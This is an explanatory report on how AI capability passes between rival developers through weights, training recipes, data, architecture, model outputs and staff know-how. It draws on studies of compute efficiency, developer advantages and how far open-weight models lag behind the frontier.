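# Which kinds of AI know-how transfer capability to a rival developer

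## The six channels and how transfer is measured

AI developers learn from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff, buying access to each other's products and sometimes stealing. Know-how transfer happens when knowledge or material passes from one developer to another and lets the recipient build or run a more capable model than it otherwise could, or do so sooner or more cheaply. Companies care because a technical lead may have taken them years of work and billions of dollars, and governments care because some of the same knowledge could give more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. No developer can guard everything equally well, so it helps to know which kinds of know-how transfer the most capability.

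The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are networks of numbers that learn from text to predict text and are then trained further to become assistants and agents. Capability can pass from one developer to another through six channels: the model's weights (the numbers themselves), the training recipe (the procedure that produced them), the training data, the architecture (the design of the network), the outputs that the finished model gives its users, and the tacit knowledge of staff (skills they have not written down). Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, comes from chips and is not know-how, but it limits what a rival can do with anything obtained through these channels.

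### How a model comes about

Most developers publish little about how they work. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. Its paper *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models, and the team released their weights (also called parameters), data and code. The largest model has 379 billion parameters.

The work starts with choosing an architecture. The team's flagship is a mixture of experts, a network that splits part of most layers into many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The flagship uses 8 out of 192, plus one that always runs. Such choices can be described briefly, and a single table summarises the configurations of all six models. Most of the choices came from other developers. Three of the other models copy their depth, width and attention layout from Qwen3, a family of models from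 the Chinese company Alibaba, and the expert layers follow a published design by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the compute. The network processes 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing and learns to predict each next token, which gives it most of its knowledge. Among other recent models, *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for its one-trillion-parameter model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 29.2 trillion. The data channel arises at this stage and covers both the raw text and the work of filtering it, mixing it and, increasingly, generating it with other models. Other models generated about ten trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining text.

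Developers work out the recipe at the same time, because discovering bad settings in the middle of a full-size run is too expensive. The K2 Team chose its settings through experiments on small models. For the batch size, the amount of text the network processes between updates of its weights, the team started at about 67 million tokens, close to the figure DeepSeek had published for a model trained on a similar number of tokens. Almost all the tests on small networks suggested that half that size would work better, so the team used half. DeepSeek's figure was free to read, but the team still had to run experiments to find out whether it suited a different model.

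After a shorter stage of training on longer and more carefully chosen documents, post-training shapes the model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The order of these stages is part of the recipe and differs between developers. The K2 Team trained five versions of its flagship model by RL, each for a domain such as search or tool use, merged their weights into one model, and then used SFT to fill the remaining gaps. NVIDIA lists SFT before RL and adds a stage in which the model learns from several teacher models.

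Post-training the K2 flagship took 13.3 days of running time, and such work can improve a model a lot. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes most of those models' practical ability to post-training. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further post-training a model it had released only three months before, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to become the strongest model with downloadable weights. Neither case separates the effect of post-training from that of other changes, so both are suggestive at most.

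All this produces a file of weights. When the developer then sells access to the model over the internet, its outputs become another channel. A customer can save the answers and any reasoning traces the service displays (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer), then train another model on them. This is called distillation.

Tacit knowledge builds up at every stage. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics RL recipe to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety (a failure known as entropy collapse). Training stalled until the team discovered that it could alternate between mathematics and coding. *K2-Horizon* describes this fix. If a fix isn't written down, only the people who found it know it, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave.

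| Channel | What passes | Size | Where it sits | What the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers | 758 GB for the K2 flagship | Servers, which the developer can centralise | Chips to run the model |
| Training recipe | Stages, algorithms, settings, data mixture | From a few lines of pseudocode to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, messages, memories | Training compute, data, engineers |
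| Training data | Text, tasks and the results of filtering | 21.6 TB for the K2 models | Bulk storage | Training compute and a workable recipe |
| Architecture | Layer layout, attention method, division into experts | One table | Code, papers, the weights themselves | Compute and data to train a new model |
| Outputs | Answers and reasoning traces | A few gigabytes per billion tokens | With the customer, once the model has answered | Access to the service, a base model, some training compute |
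| Tacit knowledge | Judgement about what to try and how to repair it | No meaningful figure | Staff | The people, plus chips and colleagues for them |

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills about a terabyte, some 300 million times the size of a page of pseudocode at about 3,000 characters. Actual file sizes depend on the precision of the numbers. The K2 flagship uses two bytes per parameter, while the 2.8 trillion parameters of *Kimi K3*, stored in four bits each, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. A person can memorize a page of pseudocode, whereas copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and a defender can watch for traffic of that volume.

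In practice, developers disclose some channels and withhold others. Publishing weights also reveals the architecture, since nobody can run the file without knowing how the numbers fit together, but it does not reveal the rest. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), most developers who publish their weights disclose their pretraining text, processing pipelines and full recipes only in part or not at all.

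### Insights, and the difference between immediate and lasting gains

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning and selecting data, post-training techniques, and methods for running a finished model faster or better, whether they exist as code or only in an expert's mind. It excludes weights, raw datasets and compute.

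RAND lists four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect. The first is complexity, since a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences is easier to steal than a bespoke training pipeline. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is the form and place in which the insight exists. An insight often exists in several media at once, and a recipe that is in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories can be stolen in three ways. Observability is the extent to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Anyone could see that reasoning models worked by writing out long chains of thought, but a subtle training trick may not be visible in the product at all.

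Two further properties affect how much the insight is worth to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life, which may be weeks or years, is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

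The same report distinguishes between weights and insights. Weights give capability at once, because the holder can run the model, fine-tune it and put it to use without doing its own research. An insight gives what RAND calls a "generative advantage", because the holder can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A rival that had learned the core techniques before publication would still have needed compute, data and engineers to train its own language models, but it could have made each generation of them far more usable.

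Stolen weights, by contrast, lose value over time, because the stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft while the developer who lost it keeps improving its models. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a rival can also use a stolen model to generate training data for its next one. RAND's distinction does not address training data or outputs. Training data look more like insights, because a developer can reuse them across model generations, while outputs look more like weights, because they reflect one teacher model at one point in time.

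### Three measures of transfer

The simplest measure is benchmark gain, the rise in a model's score on a standard test after its developer obtains something. But as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out, five points on one test may reflect a larger advance than five points on another. Tests also become outdated. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models over several years using separate tests for each era, with each era's best result set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on that scale and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, but this gap of about 36 points is hard to compare with a gap of the same size on another era's tests. Indexes that combine many benchmarks on one scale reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

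Unlike points, the compute factor has the same meaning everywhere. Suppose a developer trains one model with compute *C*, then trains another with the same compute and a new method, and the second model reaches a higher performance *p\**. Let *C′* be the compute that the old method would have needed to reach *p\**. The compute factor is *C′/C*. A factor of 3 means that the new method improves performance as much as tripling the training compute would have. The 2023 paper introduced this quantity for post-training techniques as "compute-equivalent gain", and researchers have since applied it to training methods and architectures. Moonshot AI makes a typical claim of this kind in its description of *Kimi K3*, reporting an improvement of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2.

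A single factor can mislead, because its size may depend on the scale of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function *f(C)*, where the new method with compute *C/f(C)* matches the old method with compute *C*. When they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture, the factor was 7.9 at a modest level of predictive accuracy and 29 at a stricter one. Estimates from past models are also noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median near 10, and describes its method as quite unreliable. The measure also does not suit every channel. A rival who copies a file of weights uses no training compute, so the ratio has no useful value.

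Lag is the time between a capability appearing at the leading developer and at a rival. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, reports an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models from January 2026. It equates this lag to 8 points on its combined index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lag is easy to understand and covers all six channels. But an observer can measure it only after the rival has caught up with some earlier model, and it depends on release dates, which may fall well after a developer has finished its work.

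A rough conversion links the last two measures. Effective compute counts an improvement in method as if it were extra compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year, while the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold. At threefold a year, a 2.5-fold gain equals ln 2.5 / ln 3 years, or ten months, of progress in methods. If a rival also increases its compute at the leaders' pace, its effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, and the same gain equals about four months of progress. Both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they rely on averages that may not hold for a particular method or developer.

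### What the rival would have achieved anyway

Measuring the effect of a transfer with any of these measures requires comparing the rival with the transfer to the same rival without it, on the same date. Comparing the rival before and after the transfer overstates the effect, because the rival would have improved in the meantime through its own research, published papers and other developers' open weights. The gain lasts until the rival would have reached the same capability without the transfer. If a developer steals a method that its own staff would have found two months later, it gains two months, however good the method is.

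Observed lags do not show how much capability was transferred. Raschka's 93-day figure comes from a world where all six channels are already open to some degree, and the same developer's lag could be much longer if every channel were closed. A developer that copies might also have invented more if it had been unable to copy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without transfer, so the evidence ranges from statistical comparisons to controlled experiments.

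The recipient's starting point matters just as much. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6, released the same week in April 2026, scores 151.6, and OpenAI's older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. Suppose two developers, one whose best model matched Kimi K2.6 and one whose best model matched gpt-oss-120b, had both obtained GPT-5.5's weights that April. The first would have gained 6.6 points and the second 17.4. The uncertainty intervals for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, so the first developer's gain might have been even smaller.

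How much a developer gains from better methods depends on what it lacks. A developer with plenty of chips but poor methods stands to gain a great deal from a good recipe, while one short of chips may gain little because it cannot use the recipe at the scale where it helps. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates compute-independent advances, which help at both small and large scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly with larger compute budgets. The gain also depends on which methods the developer already uses. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, the total compute factor was 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate factors would have predicted 21.7. An extra technique is therefore likely to help a developer with a well-tuned recipe less than testing the technique alone would suggest.

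Opinions differ on which channel matters most. Sella Nevo of RAND stresses protecting weights above all, in remarks reported by AFCEA, a defence and communications association. He also co-wrote the RAND report on insights, which argues that some insights are in some ways more valuable than any single model. Others put outputs first, because any customer can collect them without a break-in. Still others put people first, because written methods fail when the people using them lack the experience to apply them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes most of the best models' performance to training compute and gives proprietary methods a larger role in smaller, cheaper models. By this account, a rival without enough chips could obtain a great deal of know-how and still not reach the frontier.

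## Statistical comparisons of models and developers

Mertens and colleagues reached their conclusion about compute by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. That is far more models than anyone could train in an experiment. But developers chose their own methods, data and amounts of compute, so the researchers could only separate the effects of these choices statistically.

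### How the regression works

Most of the data come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The researchers added proprietary models from other lists. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. They estimated each model's training compute *C* as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a standard approximation. For 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they had to use figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that these are very uncertain.

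Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the regression uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*), where *y* is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. The fitted equation is:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(*C*) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. There are three periods, each nine months to a year long. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepSeek, have their own effect. The remainder is specific to each model.

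An effect of size *e* changes the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/0.789). The last period's effect is 0.692, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. The table shows how such compute factors change the score of a model that starts at 50% and of one that starts at 85%.

| Compute factor | What has this size in the regression | From 50% | From 85% |
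|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | DeepSeek's advantage over small developers | 57% | 88% |
| 7.5 | Shared progress between the first and last periods | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | Ten times more training compute | 69% | 93% |
| 41 | Spread between efficient and inefficient models of the same developer | 78% | 95% |
| 61 | The largest developer advantage over small developers | 80% | 96% |

### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

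The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times more compute, which adds 2.9 according to the regression. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3. The remainder is −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 made poor use of its compute by OpenAI's own standards. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the source of the paper's figure of 80–90%.

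That percentage applies only to the top models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explain 14%. Almost half of the variation remains unexplained.

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that passed 15%. The compute needed fell by a factor of 50 over the sample, and by almost 8,000 when they included small developers. Shared progress and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. These results suggest that a rival with few chips would gain more from a stolen recipe if it wanted a small, moderately capable model than if it wanted the best model in the world.

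### Problems with the inference

The frontier result depends on compute figures that may be wrong. As a check, the researchers dropped the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, so DeepSeek V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the top model. Compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 in log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But the paper puts V3's training compute at about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The sixteenfold difference probably arises because the paper's formula counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute's contribution falls to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress. The estimated factor for DeepSeek's methods would also be considerably higher than 2.3.

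The estimate of compute's share also depends on the slope, which is 0.467 instead of 0.789 among the 61 larger models from major developers. At the lower slope, ten times more compute raises a score from 50% to only 61%, and GPT-4.5's 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about 70% of its gain over Llama 2. Compute is still the largest influence in that calculation, but an estimate of 80–90% looks too high.

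The factor of 61 compares NVIDIA with small developers, many of them non-profits, and Microsoft's factor is close behind. Between NVIDIA and DeepSeek, the implied factor is 27. The estimates are very imprecise for the companies whose secrets a rival would most want. OpenAI's effect corresponds to a factor of about 10, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500, so these data can't show whether OpenAI has a large secret advantage or none at all. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

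A developer effect also combines recipes, datasets, teacher models and engineering skill, which the regression cannot separate. For example, the 50-fold fall in compute ends with Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by cutting down a finished model of 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute estimate covers only that training, so much of Minitron's apparent efficiency came from weights and outputs that NVIDIA already had. A rival that learned the recipe would still need a large model to start from.

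A developer effect does not show that the know-how behind it can be transferred to another developer. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Some of that spread comes from specialisation, since a model built for coding may do badly on a general test. But a company whose own teams get such different results may not have a single method that a rival could take.

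The regression also attributes the effects of some know-how to compute. Keeping a training run stable on tens of thousands of chips takes engineering skill, and a developer without it cannot use all the chips it owns. If that skill leaked, the rival could train larger models, and the regression would count the improvement as an effect of scaling.

MMLU-Pro is a public test, so developers can optimize their models for it. On MATH Level 5, a test of competition mathematics, the spread between models of the same developer rises from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers take this as a sign that some developers targeted mathematics. Compute still accounts for about three quarters of the best models' performance on MATH Level 5.

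The sample's most serious limitation for this report is that it ends in March 2025, before developers scaled up RL. It also leaves out ten reasoning models because the data do not include the compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added those ten back, compute remained the main driver at the frontier but mattered less.

Methods seem to have become more important in later models, at least below the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2 on the combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 with an estimated 45% more training compute. That is a small increase for eight months, in which a leading developer would ordinarily triple its compute, so the six-point gain probably reflects better post-training, better data or help from other developers' models. However, the uncertainty intervals of the two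 scores overlap.

### Can copying make up for ten times less compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether know-how could make up for a follower's smaller compute budget. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. The essay concludes that know-how probably could not make up for such a gap.

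If leader and follower both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the leader still has ten times more effective compute. Copying therefore closes the gap only if it helps the follower more, and the essay gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights, and staff move in both directions. Methods whose benefit grows with scale favour the leader. Copying also takes time. Even a developer that fully understood a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

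Epoch AI adds two pieces of evidence, and neither is strong. The first is that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not freed them from doing research. They might, however, be using those experiments to develop their own methods. The second is an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's market value. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is not directly comparable with compute efficiency.

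The regression's factor of 61 is measured from small developers, not from the ones that fall ten times short in compute, so it does not contradict this argument even though it is well above ten. The coefficients imply a factor of 4.6 between OpenAI and DeepSeek, which is probably too high because of the error in DeepSeek's compute. To make up a factor of ten, a follower would need two and a half improvements as large as the one Moonshot reports for Kimi K3, and the leader would have to lack all of them.

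According to Epoch AI, a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which improved efficiency much more than most methods do, could upset the conclusion. So could a change in the compute gap. Chinese developers can rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI expects export controls and the American building programme to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. It also expects training on a leader's outputs to reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

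The argument is also limited because it concerns only who leads, and a follower can become dangerous without leading. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and discovers a method that makes compute ten times as effective. A follower that copies the method reaches the level the leader had just before the discovery. The leader is still ahead by the same ratio, but if the earlier level was enough to help someone build a weapon, two developers now have that capability.

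### How far behind followers are now

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 cast doubt on the common estimate that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Broader measurements still show that Chinese and open-weight models, two groups that overlap heavily, lag behind, but estimates of the lag differ.

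Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by taking an open-weight model's score on an index that the company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, and finding the day a proprietary model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading proprietary model scored 368 at that time.

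The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and analyzes the results with a statistical method also used to score exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is a logistic function of θ − δ. CAISI estimates both from the results, then finds when the American frontier passed a given ability. CAISI (2026) used this method to put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind the frontier. It also judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

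For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the models that CAISI had tested, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months.

| Source | Model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
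| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release of the weights, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
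| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months rests partly on tests that no developer could have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 78%.

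The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests, test questions may have ended up in the training data, or the private tests may happen to cover skills in which these models are weaker. In any of these cases, a lag of two or three months on a public index probably understates the gap in general ability.

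The lag shows no clear trend either. Epoch AI reported an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, whereas AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk. The flagship models in Raschka's comparison were 71 days behind at release (Llama 3.1 405B), then 130 (DeepSeek-R1), 95 (Kimi K3) and 64 (Kimi K3.1 Pro). A single strong release can change the measured lag by months.

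### Why a lag does not identify the channel

Even an exact measure of the lag between two developers would not show how the follower caught up. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eleventh of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If better methods across the field reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the months between the two releases explain a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. At tenfold a year, the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they explain a factor of 3, leaving almost 4.

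What remains could come from Moonshot's own research, published papers, training on other developers' outputs, experienced recruits, or some mixture of these. Part of it may be an error, if the estimate for GPT-5 is too high or the index overstates Kimi's capability. The lag alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

When a lag shrinks, extra compute could also explain it. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reports using substantially more compute for RL on that model than on Kimi K3, and reworking its training software so that the extra compute would give steady returns. The lag at release fell from 95 days to 64, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the drop came from compute and how much from the improved recipe. Epoch AI guesses that Chinese developers have kept pace over a longer period because the overall compute gap has stayed about the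 same. If so, a steady lag can be explained without an increase in copying.

The pattern of a model's strengths offers slightly better evidence of distillation than its average score does. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to The Decoder, it completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It also produced no complete exploits in 41 tasks, of which the American models solved 20. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if American services refuse many hacking requests, because a developer copying their answers would then collect few examples of this skill.

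But CAISI describes these results as preliminary and drawn from a small set of benchmarks, and other causes could produce the same weakness. Moonshot may have spent little RL compute on hacking, or it may have deliberately limited the skill. Maier reports that it did this with its next model, K3.1 Pro, reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

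## Experiments on architecture and training data

When a researcher trains two models that differ in only one ingredient, a difference in their scores can be traced to that ingredient. Comparisons between companies rarely isolate a single ingredient this way. Nobody trains a frontier model twice to test one ingredient, so these experiments use models thousands of times smaller, and it is often unclear whether the results hold for large ones.

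### What changes to the architecture are worth

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced that gain. They swapped one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. They varied the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), the positional encoding (which gives the network the order of the words), normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights).

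Most swaps changed the required compute by less than a factor of two, and the schedule had little effect. Together, all the improvements, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the required compute by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale, partly because their gains overlap. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and mixtures of experts brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

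Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing factor comes from inventions that help more as compute grows. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million. In each family the prediction error, measured above a floor that no model can get below, fell as a power of compute. Suppose that this error is *A* × *C*^(−*a*) for an old design and *B* × *C*^(−*b*) for a new one. Setting the two equal gives the compute factor:

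*f(C)* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, *C* drops out and the factor is the same at every scale. The researchers found roughly this when they compared a modern transformer with one that had early versions of four components. If *b* is larger than *a*, the factor grows with *C*. LSTMs had a clearly smaller exponent than transformers. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated factor for switching from LSTMs to early transformers was 352.

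The other growing gain comes from a rule for allocating compute. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should use ten times more of each. The two rules give similar results at the small scales of the 2020 experiments and diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, assuming developers had followed the older rule.

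The full set of inventions comes to about 3,360 at that budget, but could be as little as 20 at 10¹⁶ operations. A rival with little compute would therefore get only a small part of the benefit, even if it learned everything the leader knew. It would also struggle to find such methods itself, since they can look unimpressive in small experiments. The Chinchilla rule, for example, fits in a sentence, but earlier small-scale experiments had not revealed it. Leaking such a rule would spare a rival many expensive experiments.

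The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the largest experiments, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it considerably. Both inventions are old and public, so they only indicate how much a similar discovery might be worth if a developer kept it secret. The study doesn't cover RL, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pretraining compute.

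### How much architecture rivals already share

Most developers that publish their weights now start from similar designs. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a template shared by Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which all use the same positional encoding, normalization and activation function. Among larger models, Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the K2 Team also took its expert layers from DeepSeek. A rival can get a competitive architecture for free, so a leaked one is valuable only to the extent that it improves on these.

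Yang and colleagues also tested whether a finished model could move to a different architecture without losing its abilities. They chose Orion-14B, an older model that is strong in East Asian languages but needs custom code to run. Its main structural difference from the Llama template is the normalization. For an activation *a*ᵢ with mean μ, standard deviation σ and root mean square RMS, the two versions are:

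Orion: (*a*ᵢ − μ)/σ × γᵢ + βᵢ

Llama: *a*ᵢ/RMS × θᵢ

When the mean is close to zero, σ and RMS are nearly equal, so the formulas differ only by the added term βᵢ. Measurements inside Orion confirmed that the means were tiny, so the researchers set θ equal to γ, dropped β, and copied all the other weights unchanged.

At first, the copied model's average on six standard tests fell from 60.8 to 31.2, and its score on school arithmetic problems fell from 45.9% to 1.5%. The researchers then trained it to reproduce the original's outputs on about 123 million tokens of text, which took four days on a single GPU. The average recovered to 60.5 and the arithmetic score to 44.7%. The model also kept its ability to write code and hold long conversations, although the training text contained no examples of either.

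An unfamiliar format is thus a small obstacle for a rival that holds another developer's weights, at least when the difference is as minor as this one. Yang and colleagues kept the model's dimensions, attention layout and tokenizer, and did not demonstrate harder conversions. The method also needs the original weights, both as a starting point and as a teacher, so a rival that knew only Orion's architecture could not have used it to recover Orion's abilities.

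### Changing only the data

Datasets are harder to compare than architectures. Some text is easier to predict, so a model can look better just because its dataset is more repetitive. Researchers usually compare datasets by training the same kind of model on each and testing all the models on the same benchmark questions.

DataComp-LM compared training datasets on a large scale in 2024. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it reported a tenfold efficiency gain for its own filtered dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The training runs used 10²⁰ to 10²² operations.

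For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. Patel and Han used the same tokenizer in every run and chose the best model size for each combination. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7, and six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.

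| Change | Compute used | Compute factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 1.3 × 10²² (extrapolated) | 352 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 1.3 × 10²² (calculated) | 3.7 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Older web data to DataComp-LM's dataset | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 10 | DataComp-LM |
| 2019 recipe to 2025 recipe | 10¹⁹ | 3.7 | Patel and Han |
| 2019 data to 2025 data | 10¹⁹ | 12 | Patel and Han |
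| Both recipe and data, 2019 to 2025 | 10¹⁹ | about 15 | Patel and Han |

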